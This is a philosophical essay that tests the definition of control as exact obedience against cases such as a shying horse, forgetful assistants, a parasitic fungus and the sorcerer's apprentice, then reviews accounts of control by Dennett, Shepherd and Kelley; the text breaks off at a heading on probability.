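# Does control require exact obedience? The instruction-following definition of control and its problems

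## The strict definition of control and what it claims

Control is a relation between something that directs and something that takes direction. A driver controls a car, an officer controls soldiers, and a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Engineers, sociologists, philosophers and lawyers define control quite differently. They mostly agree that the controller (the agent in control) affects what happens with the controlee (the agent or system under control), but they disagree about how much and in what way.

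Under the strict definition, which is modeled on giving orders, X controls Y if and only if Y carries out all of X's instructions and does nothing else. An instruction here is a communicated direction to do something or to refrain from it, as distinct from the wish behind it. Y is therefore out of control if it skips even one instruction, or if it carries out every instruction but also does something it wasn't instructed to do.

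The definition is the exact form of a common assumption, not the proposal of a particular author. People make this assumption when they treat any disobedience as proof that control has failed, or a subordinate's initiative as a loss of control. Some published accounts come close to the definition. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, list following direct orders as one of four types of control over AI. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility, a property that some researchers want AI systems to have, as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Like the strict definition, this requires compliance and limits what else the agent may do, but the limit is far narrower than "nothing else".

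### The two conditions

Let I be the set of things that X instructs Y to do, and D the set of things that Y does. The "all" condition is that Y carries out every instruction (I ⊆ D). The "only" condition is that Y does nothing that X did not instruct (D ⊆ I). Two sets that contain each other are equal, so the strict definition is equivalent to D = I.

Suppose a householder leaves a house-sitter two instructions, to feed the cat and to lock the back door. A sitter who feeds the cat but forgets the door breaks the "all" condition, and one who does both jobs but also repaints the kitchen breaks the "only" condition. A sitter who feeds the cat, forgets the door and repaints the kitchen breaks both.

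The notation has two odd consequences. First, if Y may do only what X has instructed, prohibitions are redundant. "Don't smoke in the house" adds nothing, because smoking was never in I. Yet people who give instructions often issue prohibitions too, which suggests that they don't assume everything they left unmentioned is forbidden. Second, if X gives no instructions, I is empty and X controls anything that does nothing, including every stone.

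### Why "only" needs a looser reading

Suppose X tells Y to close the door. Y still has to choose which hand to use, how fast to move, and whether to push the handle or the panel. X could add detail ("with your left hand, slowly"), but Y would still have to choose a grip and the angle of the wrist, and no finite instruction specifies every feature of a movement. If the "only" condition is taken literally, then, it is never met, and nobody has ever controlled anybody. This argument is too quick to establish that control is rare.

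Part of the trouble is that the members of I are descriptions of acts, while the members of D are particular acts. Kit Fine's *Compliance and Command I* (2018) offers a way to connect them, by taking the meaning of an imperative to be given by the actions that comply with it or contravene it. Let C(i) be the set of acts that would comply with instruction i. The "all" condition now requires D to contain at least one act from C(i) for every instruction i to do something, and no act that contravenes an instruction to refrain. The "only" condition requires every act in D to belong to C(i) for some i. Closing the door with the left hand and closing it with the right both belong to C(close the door), so the choice of hand no longer counts against Y.

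This helps, but Y also gets out of a chair, crosses the room, breathes and perhaps hums, and none of these is an act of closing a door. The "only" condition has to be weakened to allow them, and there are two workable ways to do this.

On a prohibition reading, Y does nothing forbidden. If F is the set of forbidden acts, D and F have no member in common (D ∩ F = ∅). This reading allows Y to cross the room or hum, but it also allows Y to sell the house unless X thought to forbid it. It rules out only the acts on X's list, and nobody can list every unwanted act.

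On a scope reading, Y does nothing *relevant* outside the scope of the instructions. Let S, the scope, be the set of acts that comply with some instruction or are ordinary means of complying with it, and let R be the set of acts that matter to the relation between X and Y. Then every act of Y's that falls in R must also fall in S (D ∩ R ⊆ S). Selling the house matters and lies outside the scope, so it is a breach, while breathing doesn't matter and so is not. This reading is probably closer to what people mean when they complain that a subordinate "went beyond the instructions", but it requires someone to decide what belongs in R. If X decides afterwards, by noticing what she minds, the test depends on her wishes rather than her instructions, and the definition was meant to keep those apart. Someone therefore has to fix R in advance, as a job description or a machine's specification more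 or less does.

### Versions of the definition

Even with the "only" condition repaired, the strict definition is a family of definitions, and its members disagree about cases.

The simplest version of the definition covers only the instructions that X actually gave, so luck can satisfy it. A man who orders the tide to go out just as it turns gets what he ordered, but nobody supposes that he controls the sea. The tide would have gone out even if he had ordered something different. A stronger version therefore covers whatever X *might* have instructed: for every set of instructions I in some class, if X gave I, then Y would carry out all and only I. Neither the sea nor the stone meets this condition. The class has to be limited because no controlee can do everything, and the natural limit is the controlee's range, meaning the states or actions open to it.

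The sociologist Max Weber drew a similar line in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). A big bank may be strong enough to force other banks into a cartel, but for Weber that alone does not put it in command of them. It is in command if its management can issue orders that the others will probably obey "regardless of particular content", and if someone supervises how they are carried out. Control can also depend on circumstances. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) gives the example of a skilled driver who keeps control of the car in bad weather and when tired, while a poorer driver may keep it only in good conditions. A full statement of the stronger version would have to name both the instructions and the circumstances it covers.

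Versions of the definition also differ on whether Y must follow the literal words of an instruction or their intended meaning. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, distinguishes several degrees of control on this point. An agent under "explicit control" takes expressed desires literally. Under "implicit control" it uses common sense to reformulate them slightly, and under "aligned control" it also infers the intention behind them. A traditional illustration is the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) quotes the poem that tells this story to illustrate a warning it associates with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that ordinary language is too weak to specify how automata should behave. On the literal version, the apprentice controls the broom for as long as it carries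 water as instructed, and the flood results from his badly worded instruction. On the intended-meaning version, he has lost control once the bath is full and the broom keeps fetching water.

Both versions have problems. Under the literal version, perverse compliance counts as control. The other version depends on what X meant, which X may never have decided, and Y has to interpret it. This gives Y some discretion, which the "only" condition was meant to remove.

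Whether X has control also depends on whether I is compared with D for each act or over a whole period. If an assistant receives a hundred instructions from X in a month and carries out ninety-nine, X had control ninety-nine times when each act is judged separately, but had no control over the month as a whole. If the assistant carries out each instruction with a probability of 0.99, and the lapses are independent, the chance of carrying out all hundred is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. Over a long enough period, even a very reliable controlee will fail. Judging a whole period also raises a problem when X changes an instruction. If X says at nine o'clock to post a letter by noon, and at ten to keep it back, no conduct satisfies both instructions, so it is sensible to count only the instructions still in force when Y acts.

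### Control and its neighbours

Weber distinguishes control from power and authority, which are sometimes confused with it. He defines power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. "Imperative control" (the translators' phrase for the German *Herrschaft*) is narrower. It is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given specific content. When people accept the controller's claim to command as legitimate, Weber calls this authority. A robber with a gun has power over his victim and, for a few minutes, something like control, but he has no authority. An officer whose troops have stopped obeying him may still formally hold the authority of his rank, but he no longer controls them.

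Obedience, on the other hand, is something the controlee does. For Weber, a person obeys when their action "in essentials" follows a course such that the content of the command may be taken as the basis of the action for its own sake. This is looser than the strict definition because it allows small deviations, but tighter because it involves a reason for acting, whereas D = I requires only that two sets match. If a soldier was about to sit down anyway and sits when the sergeant says "sit", the action matches the order whether or not the order influenced it. The strict definition builds control out of such matches and adds the "only" condition, which has no counterpart in Weber's definition of imperative control.

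Influence is weaker than any of these. It means affecting what another does without being able to direct it. A friend's advice, a rival's prices and a rainy morning all influence people. Weber also keeps influence separate, and mentions influence from erotic attractiveness or from skill in sport or discussion.

Many technical definitions of control leave out instructions or give them a smaller role. Remmelt's *Limits to Control* defines A's control over B as A's ability to influence B to achieve the states that A desires. A farmer who keeps cows in a field with a good fence meets this definition without giving them instructions. Conversely, a gardener may water the roses exactly as instructed, but frost may still kill them, so the owner doesn't get the desired result despite perfect compliance.

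The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin does define control in terms of commands. In *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands* (1991), he says that a system C controls a system S if C receives statements from S and sends commands to it, but he does not require S to carry them out. The strict definition, by contrast, requires perfect execution but does not require the controller to learn what happened. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, a later and fuller account, adds three elements missing from D = I: a goal; feedback, which is information about results that the controller uses to correct its next action; and disturbances, which are outside influences that push results off course.

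*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) differs most sharply from the strict definition because it treats instruction and control as separate abilities. Instruction is the ability to convey to an AI system what it should do, which is "bound to fail from time to time". Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of the situation, especially when people cannot understand or instruct the system in the normal way, and it includes shutting the system down or dismantling it. Control in this sense matters most when instruction fails, and under the strict definition people have already lost control by then.

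Control *over* something also differs from being *in control* of one's own affairs, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ability to set and get goals. A person can have one without the other, and two agents can have different kinds at the same time. *Behavioral Control*, an interactive demonstration in which a sheepdog steers a stray sheep, calls the sheep the "controlee", but its measurements show both animals controlling successfully. The dog determines where the sheep goes, while the sheep continues to manage a variable of its own. The strict definition concerns control over another, and it doesn't allow the controlee to manage any variables of its own unless the scope reading permits some as irrelevant.

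### The appeal of the definition

One reason to start from exact obedience, despite the many rival definitions, is that an outsider can check it. Anyone with a record of the instructions and of what Y did can compare the two without knowing what X hoped for or what Y thought about it. This holds only for the version that takes actual instructions literally, since the others require a view about what the instructions meant or what would have happened. The comparison also helps an engineer or employer investigating an accident to locate the fault. If the result is bad although D = I, either the instructions were bad or something outside the relation intervened. If D and I differ, the place to look is the controlee or the channel between X and Y.

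The definition also distinguishes control from influence. If affecting what people do were enough for control, advertisers would control shoppers and the weather would control everyone. The definition excludes both because neither makes people's acts match a set of instructions.

A defender might add that a sharp definition can be worth having even if real cases don't fit it exactly. Weber argues that clear analytical distinctions matter more because the transitions between kinds of domination are gradual, and that the rarity of his pure types of authority is no objection to formulating them. This seems right, but it only supports using the strict definition as a standard for measuring how far real relations fall short. It doesn't support "if and only if", under which a relation that falls slightly short isn't control at all. Weber himself defines imperative control as a probability, so his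 definition allows for degrees.

The strict definition fits simple machines best. Turchin points out that a driver can treat the steering wheel as a channel that carries commands to the wheels on the road. On dry tarmac those wheels turn as far as the driver commands and otherwise stay put, so D = I, or nearly so. A lamp and its switch fit the definition even better. Anyone who forms an idea of control from switches and steering wheels will arrive at something like the strict definition, and it describes those devices correctly. But the fit depends on how little the devices can do. The lamp has only two states, on and off, and the switch has a position for each, so the lamp can do nothing uninstructed. A house-sitter with a free afternoon and a tin of paint can do much more, and two instructions about a cat and a door cover very little of it.

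## Test cases: control without full obedience, and obedience without control

The strict definition uses "if and only if", so it makes exact obedience both necessary and sufficient for control. One case of control without exact obedience would refute it, and so would one case of exact obedience without control.

### A horse that shies at a puddle

Suppose a woman rides a trained horse from a farm to a village, an hour away along a woodland path. She directs it with reins, legs and weight, and it turns, slows and walks on as she asks. Halfway there, she rides straight at a puddle, and the horse leaps sideways off the path. The leap lasts a second or two. She stays in the saddle, rides a few strides in the direction it is already going, turns it in a circle and brings it back to the path. On the second attempt the horse walks through the puddle, and they reach the village at about the time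 she planned.

Riders are used to horses shying and to regaining control afterwards. The USDA Forest Service's *Equestrian Design Guidebook for Trails, Trailheads, and Campgrounds* explains that horses are prey animals whose main defence is flight. Reflective surfaces can startle them, and many avoid mud puddles until they are surer of their footing. A horse that shies moves quickly away from the disturbance, sometimes fast enough to throw its rider. The riding magazine *Horse Sport* advises riders to recover by riding forward with the horse and turning it onto a balanced circle, rather than pulling back on the reins.

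Most people would say that the woman controlled her horse on this ride. By the strict definition, she didn't control it on the ride as a whole. The horse didn't go straight on when she told it to, which breaks the "all" condition, and it made a leap she hadn't instructed, which breaks the "only" condition. Under the scope reading, the leap is still a breach, because leaping sideways isn't an ordinary means of walking down a path and it matters to the rider. Under the prohibition reading, the leap is allowed unless she had forbidden it, but the "all" condition still fails. Interpreting her instructions by their intended meaning doesn't change the result, because she meant exactly what she signalled. The stronger version also covers whatever she might have instructed, so if the circumstances it covers include puddles, she lacks control of this horse even on a dry day.

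Now suppose that the horse bolts at the puddle instead, and gallops back to its stable whatever she does. According to the USDA Forest Service, experienced riders can hold a well-trained animal in check under most circumstances, but a strong enough stimulus will override even the best conditioning. Judged over the whole ride, the rider lacks control under the strict definition whether the horse shies or bolts. But riders care most about what happens after the horse disobeys, and that is where the two cases differ. So besides sounding wrong when applied to the first ride, the definition fails to distinguish a minor lapse from an emergency.

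### Three assistants

An employer gives her assistant fifty errands a month, and he forgets one. He does nothing she didn't ask for, so only the "all" condition fails. It fails for that errand, and therefore for the month. The stronger version also fails, because he might forget any errand she gave him.

If the assistant forgets each errand with a probability of 0.02, independently of the rest, he has about a 36 per cent chance of doing all fifty. If the employer checks the list every evening and asks again for any errand he missed, an errand stays undone after the second day only if he forgets it twice, which has a probability of 0.02<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0004. The chance that all fifty get done is then 0.9996<sup>50</sup>, or about 98 per cent. The employer has much more control over whether her errands get done, even though the assistant is no more obedient than before.

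The reason for a lapse matters too. A second assistant also leaves one errand in fifty undone, but it is always the one he disapproves of. His employer is much worse off, because she can't get him to do anything he objects to. If she gave him ten such errands next month, he would leave all ten undone. The stronger version correctly includes instructions she might have given, but it is an all-or-nothing test, so both assistants fail it.

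A third assistant does all fifty errands, notices that his employer's passport is about to expire, and brings her the renewal form. He meets the "all" condition but fails the "only" condition on the literal and scope readings, though not on the prohibition reading. Yet it would be odd to say that she had lost control of him.

It is tempting to say that she keeps control because the extra task was welcome, but I-would-have-liked-that isn't the right test. Suppose the form annoys her, she tells him to leave her papers alone, and he does. She is in control even though the task was unwelcome. Or suppose that she is delighted with the form, but he would have gone on handling her papers whatever she said. Then the task was welcome and she has no control over him in that matter. What makes the difference is whether her word could stop him. (Strict compliance with the "only" condition can even be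 a weapon, as when employees "work to rule" to put pressure on an employer.)

### Control with no instructions

In all these cases somebody gives instructions, but the fungus *Ophiocordyceps* gets a very specific result from the ants it infects without instructing them to do anything. Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, followed infected carpenter ants in a Thai rainforest. Healthy ants of this species nest high in the canopy, rarely come down, and don't bite leaves. The infected ones wandered alone over low plants, with repeated convulsions that often made them fall. Around noon they bit into the veins of leaves near the ground, and they died there with their jaws locked. A stalk later grows out of the dead ant's head and releases spores. Hughes and colleagues describe the infected ant as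 a fungal genome "expressing fungal behavior through the body of an ant".

The fungus issues no instructions, so I is empty. The "all" condition then holds trivially, but the "only" condition fails because the ant walks, falls and bites. The prohibition reading does make the fungus a controller, but only because an ant can't break a prohibition that nobody has issued. By the same reasoning, the fungus also controls every healthy ant in the forest.

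A defender can answer that the fungus controls the ant's body and not the ant, and there is evidence for this. In *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks*, Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined ants at the moment of the bite. They found fungal cells throughout the body, including networks around the muscles, but none in the brain, and inferred that the fungus controls behaviour from outside the brain. In a Penn State news release about this work, *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite*, senior author David Hughes compared the fungus to a puppeteer. *Zombie ant death grip due to hypercontracted mandibular muscles* (2019) adds that fungal structures penetrate the jaw muscles, which may help clamp the jaws shut. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, treats the fungus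 as controlling what the ant can do rather than what it wants. If this is right, the ant no more follows instructions than a marionette does, and a definition about agents who carry out instructions needn't cover it.

The biology is less settled than the puppet comparison suggests. Hughes himself noted that the fungus may alter the brain chemically. In *Mechanisms behind the Madness*, de Bekker, Beckerson and Elya (2021) pointed out that other fungi also destroy the tissues of living insects without producing such precise behaviour, so tissue damage alone is unlikely to explain it. They also stressed that nobody had yet proved any of the proposed mechanisms. In *The First of Us*, a preprint, Beckerson, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested a fungal peptide that binds to a protein found in neurons. Ants injected with it spent longer near a pad soaked in citronella, an insect repellent, touched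 other ants with their antennae less often, and clustered less with their nestmates. The peptide seems to dull the ant's sense of smell, and the tests on ants detected no effect on movement. *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target*, a review, describes computer predictions that fungal proteins bind to dozens of ant receptors, many of them for signalling chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin.

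So the claim that the parasite controls "only the body" may be right about the bite but wrong about the earlier stages, when the ant drifts away from its colony. An ant that leaves because it can no longer smell its nestmates is still moving itself, but on bad information. In that case the parasite is more like a swindler than a puppeteer, and swindlers don't give their victims complete instructions either.

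A jailer who locks a cell door also controls something without giving an instruction. The jailer uses the prisoner's surroundings to control where he is, but doesn't determine whether the prisoner sleeps, sings or plans his escape. Rudnick calls the fungus's method "a kind of boxing method", where boxing means containing an AI system so that it can't affect the outside world. This conflates two kinds of control. A lock rules out some acts and leaves the prisoner to choose among the rest, while the fungus brings about one particular act.

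Rudnick adds the useful qualification that a limit is insignificant if it would have held anyway, as when someone builds an AI system and "limits" it to travelling no faster than light. Similarly, a jailer gains no control by locking a door that has already rusted shut.

The defender's best option is probably to narrow the definition so that it covers only control *by instruction*. The fungus and the jailer are then no longer counterexamples, and this is a legitimate change because a theory of command doesn't have to cover other kinds of control. But the narrower definition leaves out the control a prison governor has over inmates who ignore every order and still can't get out. Anyone who argues from "they won't carry out all our instructions" to "we can't control them" would therefore have to show separately that locks and similar measures won't work.

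### Obedience without control

The sorcerer's apprentice is the standard example of the opposite failure, though the poem fits it less neatly than people remember. In Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling*, the apprentice orders a broom to carry water to fill the bath. The broom fills the tub and then every basin. The apprentice orders it to stand still, but realises that he has forgotten the magic word, and the broom carries on. He splits it with a hatchet, and both halves get up and fetch water.

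The strength of the counterexample depends on whether "stand still" counts as an instruction. If it does, the broom disobeys it, the "all" condition fails from that point on, and the definition correctly implies that the apprentice has lost control. The counterexample then applies only to the short interval between the full bath and the shout, and only on the literal version. But perhaps nothing except the magic word can reach the broom, so the apprentice's shout communicates nothing. In that case the broom obeys exactly, carrying out every instruction it receives and doing nothing else, yet the apprentice has no control at all as the house floods.

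The ending supports the second description. The master comes home, orders the brooms into the corner, and the flood stops. The master knows what to say, and so controls the same brooms that the apprentice couldn't stop. The strict definition can't account for this difference, because it concerns only whether conduct matches instructions. The stronger version could, but only if its class of possible instructions depended on what the controller is able to instruct as well as on the controlee's range.

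Programmers also complain that computers get out of their control by doing exactly what they order. Suppose a man tells his computer to delete every file he hasn't opened for two years, and it deletes his family photographs. Here D = I, but he is horrified. I don't think a defender of the definition has to concede anything, since a driver who turns the wheel the wrong way and hits a wall was still controlling the car, though badly. Likewise, the man controlled his computer but not what happened to his photographs, because he didn't know that his instruction covered them.

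This defence weakens as the ignorance grows. Imagine a tourist who speaks no Hungarian and reads random sentences from a phrasebook to a taxi driver in Budapest. The driver does all and only what each sentence tells him, and would have done the same with any other sentences. If we take the sentences literally, this satisfies even the stronger version of the definition, yet the tourist has almost no control over the taxi. The defender may reply that sentences the tourist doesn't understand aren't really *his* instructions. That seems right, but it adds a requirement about the controller's knowledge that D = I doesn't contain.

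Coincidence is easier to deal with, because the stronger version already excludes it, just as it excludes the man who orders the tide to go out. The USDA Forest Service notes that horses easily retrace their routes, so a beginner riding one home might signal left and right at the turns it was about to take anyway. She does not control the horse, because it would not obey if she asked it to go to the village instead.

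Someone may still control an outcome that would have happened anyway. Carter describes an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a driver coasts downhill, is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and may never intervene. For Frankfurt, it is enough for control that the driver was prepared to intervene if necessary and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. The car might have taken the same course with nobody at the wheel, but the driver, unlike the beginner on the horse, could have changed it.

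### The implicit-instructions reply

A defender can say that most of the trouble comes from taking instructions too literally. A cook who tells a helper to put water in a pan doesn't add "and stop before it overflows", because any helper will understand that as part of the instruction. Such implicit parts therefore belong in I. On this view, the apprentice instructed the broom to fetch water *until the bath was full*, and the broom disobeyed. That limit is plausible, since Goethe has him state the purpose in the order itself. The man with the photographs implicitly told his computer to spare whatever he would obviously want to keep, and the computer disobeyed too. The third assistant was following an implicit standing instruction to look after his employer's affairs, so he was instructed to bring the passport form.

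This is a strong reply, because people communicate more than they say. How well it works depends on what we include in I.

On a modest view, I includes whatever a competent hearer would take X to have conveyed by those words in that setting. This is still a view about instructions, and it handles the cook and probably the bath. But a competent hearer wouldn't take "post these letters" to include "and check my passport", so the view doesn't cover the third assistant. It may not cover the photographs either, because "not opened for two years" is a clear test and the photographs met it.

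On a generous view, I includes whatever X would have wanted if she had thought of it. This deals with all three cases. But let W be the set of things X would want Y to do. If I always matches W, then D = I is equivalent to D = W, and what X communicated, if anything, no longer matters. If a stranger studied the employer and secretly did exactly what she would have wanted, he would be under her perfect control, even though she had never heard of him.

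The problem gets worse when her instructions conflict with her wishes. Suppose she panics one morning and tells her assistant to sell all her shares. He refuses, judging correctly that she would regret the sale by the evening. He has done what she would have wanted on reflection, so by the test D = W she controls him perfectly even though he refused a direct order. If he had sold the shares as instructed, she would have lost control of him by the same test. An assistant like that may be worth having, but that doesn't support defining control as obedience to instructions. A definition in terms of W is about wishes or goals, so its defender can no longer check for control by comparing a record of instructions with a record of acts.

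The reply doesn't help with the horse either. The rider told it to go straight on, and that was what she wanted. Crediting her with the implicit instruction "get me to the village as best you can", which the horse did carry out, doesn't solve the problem, because that goal allows for failure. If every instruction makes the same allowance, forgetting an errand isn't disobedience either.

### The momentary-loss reply

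A more promising way to defend the strict definition against the horse example is to accept that the rider lost control, but only for two seconds. She had control before the leap and regained it afterwards. The definition gives this result when applied to each act separately, and riders themselves talk this way. Horse Sport describes the circle as a way to bring a horse "back into control", which implies that the horse was briefly out of it.

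This seems right about the leap, since the rider didn't control that step. But she was also riding to the village, and we can ask whether she controlled the *journey*. If controlling a journey requires controlling every step, she didn't, and neither does any rider whose horse stumbles. If it doesn't, then control of the journey is something other than D = I applied to each step in turn, and the strict definition leaves it undefined.

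The second answer is much more plausible. Even while the horse was in the air, their destination that morning still depended on the rider's choice. If she had decided on a different village, they would have gone there. Similarly, a typist who hits a wrong key on every page and corrects it each time controls what the letter says without having controlled every keystroke. Frankfurt's remark about the coasting driver also supports this answer, since the rider was ready to intervene throughout and could do so effectively enough. The parallel isn't exact. The driver could change the car's course at once, whereas the rider couldn't stop the leap and could only deal with its consequences. Frankfurt was also explaining what makes a movement an action, and *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticises later versions of that project.

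Some parasites affect their hosts' behavior only intermittently. *Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics* describes a temporary and reversible change that lancet liver fluke larvae cause in ants. During the cooler hours, infected ants climb plants and clamp their jaws onto petals or leaf veins, where grazing mammals are presumably more likely to swallow them. If this counts as control, the ant's hours of normal behavior don't change that, as long as it climbs again.

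Whether a brief loss of control matters to the whole depends on what the controller can still correct. If the puddle were on a path along a cliff, and the horse made the same leap in response to the same signal, losing control of that one step would end the journey and kill the rider. Yet the mismatch between D and I would be the same as in the wood, and would last just as long. To explain why she kept control of one journey and not the other, we have to mention where she was going and whether she could recover, which the strict definition leaves out.

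The defender can therefore coherently keep the strict definition for single steps and add a separate account of how control of steps contributes to control of journeys. But most of the control that people worry about losing, over a company, a child or a machine, is control of journeys, which only the added account would explain.

### What judgements about cases can establish

One good counterexample refutes an "if and only if" claim, and the horse is a good one because it is so ordinary. To reject it, a defender would have to hold that hardly anyone has ever controlled a horse for the length of a ride. The tourist in the taxi is a similar counterexample in the other direction, a case of obedience without control. The fungus is weaker evidence, since someone could reasonably say that biologists use "control" as a vivid word for "cause", and intuitions about the deleted photographs change once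 we distinguish the computer from the files.

These judgements are about the ordinary meaning of "control". Anyone can still stipulate a stricter sense, as engineers and lawyers often do with ordinary words, but they then have to keep to that sense. If a rider lacks control of her horse in the strict sense, we can't infer from this whether she is safe or whether she will get to the village.

It is also easier to refute a definition with test cases than to choose its replacement with them. The rider's success fits both the idea that control is readiness to intervene and the idea that it is reliably getting the result one wants. A further case can rule out some candidates. If her horse had bolted and happened to run to the village, she would have arrived without controlling anything, so reaching the goal can't be sufficient for control. But no case of this kind settles how much disobedience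 is compatible with control. A horse that shies once in an hour is under control, and one that shies every ten yards probably isn't. Somewhere in between, riders would disagree, and probably none of them would be mistaken.

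## Philosophical accounts of control that allow deviation

A replacement for the strict definition has to specify what kind of disobedience is compatible with control, and how much. Philosophers have proposed several definitions that allow some disobedience. Many of these philosophers were working on free will, or on the difference between doing something and having it happen to you, so their definitions often describe a person's control over her own movements. They need some adjustment before they apply to control over something else, such as a rider's control over a horse that shies at a puddle.

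### Getting the controlee into the state you want

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, Daniel Dennett defines control this way: A controls B if and only if A can put B into "whichever of B's normal range of states" A wants. If A wants B in a state that B is capable of, but has no way to put it there, A's control falls short "to that extent". Gentry (2020) quotes the full definition in *Extended Control Systems*.

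Dennett's definition resembles the stronger version of the strict definition. Both concern what would happen if the controller chose differently, and both limit control to what is within the controlee's range. But Dennett's refers to wants and states instead of instructions and acts. If the rider wants the horse to be in the village, she only needs to be able to get it there. His definition also has no "only" condition, so the horse may leap sideways or snatch at a leaf, as long as the rider can then move it into the next state she wants.

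The formula sets no time limit. If "can" means *sooner or later*, the rider who got her horse through the puddle on the second attempt controlled it throughout. But so did the rider whose horse bolted home, provided that she can ride it to the village tomorrow. If "can" means *at once*, the first rider lost control at the puddle, and the formula has the same problem as the strict definition. A usable version has to specify how soon the horse must obey, and the limit will be stricter on a cliff path than in a wood.

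The "normal range" also has to include whatever the controlee is able to do, whether or not it is inclined to do it. An assistant might never do errands he disapproves of. If those errands fell outside his normal range because he doesn't normally do them, his failure to do them wouldn't count against his employer's control, and she would count as controlling him more completely the more stubborn he was. Dennett's second sentence avoids this problem because it is about what B is *capable* of.

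In a later lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) distinguishes control from causation by comparing ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does, but he can't change its course once it has left the gun. A drone pilot can keep steering the drone during its flight, and Dennett points out that all of this control depends on feedback about the effects of each push of the joystick. The rider has feedback too, since she feels the leap as it happens. Without it, she could hardly have turned the horse back to the path.

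### Success rates

Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, starts from agents' control over their own behaviour. He imagines Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who intends to hit a home run, shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits one. Frankie's behaviour matches his intention perfectly, but nobody would say he controlled where the ball went. According to Shepherd, Frankie can't repeat the hit, especially if the ball comes in slightly faster or an inch higher.

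Shepherd therefore measures an agent's control by a success rate. For a given intention, we choose how closely the agent's behaviour has to match the intention's content, which for Shepherd is a plan. Her degree of control is how often she would match it that closely across a large and "well-selected" set of circumstances in which she tries. In Shepherd's example, Bill aims at the bullseye in a hundred circumstances. He hits it 11 times, comes within an inch of it 46 times, and comes within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how much accuracy we require. Shepherd doubts that talk of Bill's *total* control refers to anything precise.

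Suppose on a hundred mornings like this one the rider would reach the village 97 times, 60 of them without the horse leaving the path. Her control is then 0.97 over reaching the village and 0.6 over reaching it by the path. Shying lowers only the second figure, while frequent bolting lowers both. On a cliff path, shying would lower the first figure too. The success rate therefore distinguishes a minor lapse from an emergency, which the strict definition couldn't do because it accepts only a perfect match and a success rate of 1.

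Shepherd's account also distinguishes between the two assistants who each leave one errand in fifty undone, because Shepherd measures control separately for each intention. The forgetful assistant's employer has control of 0.98 over any errand, while the disapproving assistant's employer has control of 1 over the errands the assistant accepts and 0 over the others.

A high match isn't enough for the *exercise* of control, as Frankie's case shows. In another of Shepherd's examples, Becky means to sink a basketball without touching the rim. In one case a poor shot drops in after an odd bounce, and in another a better shot rolls round the rim and out. Shepherd denies that she exercised more control in the first case just because the ball went in. His final account requires the behaviour to come about through the causal pathways normally responsible for the agent's successes. On this account,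 the rider whose horse bolts and happens to run to the village doesn't exercise control, because she doesn't get there through her usual use of reins, legs and weight.

The weak point is the term "well-selected". For Shepherd, a set of circumstances is well-selected if it gives an interesting measure of control, and he offers several ways of choosing one. We can hold everything outside the agent fixed (narrow control) or vary it (wide control). We can also include motives that interfere with the intention (hot control) or leave them out (cold control). For example, a basketball player who makes 91 per cent of his free throws might miss the one that would save the game because he is nervous. The figures for the same rider can differ greatly between sets, and she has nearly perfect control if the set leaves out puddles. This is fine as long as a claim like "the rider has control of 0.97" also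 specifies the set.

### An aim, a margin and an explanation

Most of Shepherd's account concerns an agent's control of its own behaviour. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, also focuses mainly on this, but she begins with the general case in which x controls a movement of y, and treats self-control as the case where x and y are the same. This makes her definition easier to apply to a horse. It has three conditions, all relative to some description of the movement. First, x must aim for y to move in that way while y is doing so. Second, the match between aim and movement must have enough "modal support", meaning it would also have held if things had been slightly different. Third, the explanation of this supported match must include x's aim and centre on x.

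The relativity to descriptions helps here because the horse's movement that morning was both a walk to the village and a walk to the village with a leap in the middle. The rider aimed only at the first, so she can control the movement as a trip to the village without controlling it as a trip with a leap in it. We no longer have to choose between saying she controlled the horse and saying she didn't.

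Kelley distinguishes two kinds of modal support. In her example, one basketball player can make an ordinary free throw in all sorts of conditions. Another can make many kinds of free throw, off the backboard or off the rim, but only in very precise conditions. The first player's success is robust, and the second's is sensitive to what she aims at. Both have considerable control, but of different kinds. The rider has some of each, since she would still have arrived if it had rained, and would have arrived somewhere else if she had chosen to.

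The third condition deals with success that is due to someone else. Kelley imagines that you intend to kick your leg, and a mind-reading doctor who wants to oblige you taps your knee. Your intention helps explain the kick, and the doctor is skilled enough to bring it about in many circumstances, but only the doctor controls it. If you had known about the doctor and had intended to kick by means of the tap, you would both have controlled the kick, in different ways and degrees. Controllers can therefore work through machines and other agents, provided that they *use* them rather than merely benefit from them by luck.

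This lets in a doubtful case. A tired carter, knowing that his horse will find its way home in any weather, climbs onto the cart intending the horse to take him home, and dozes off. If a sleeping man can still have an aim, he meets all three conditions. He aims for the horse to go home, it would do so in many circumstances, and he is using its habit as a means. But he is relying on the horse more than controlling it, because he can't make it go anywhere else while he sleeps. Kelley could answer that the carter has robustness without sensitivity, as her first player does, and so has one kind of control. That seems a fair description of his getting home, but less so of his relation to the horse.

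Kelley also disagrees with Dennett's emphasis on feedback. A frog that shoots out its tongue at a fly can't correct the tongue's path on the way, but Kelley thinks this can still be an action, and so a case of control. The disagreement is smaller than it looks if we separate single movements from journeys. A good enough aim can make up for the lack of correction over a fraction of a second, but not over an hour's ride on a horse that may shy.

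### Probability

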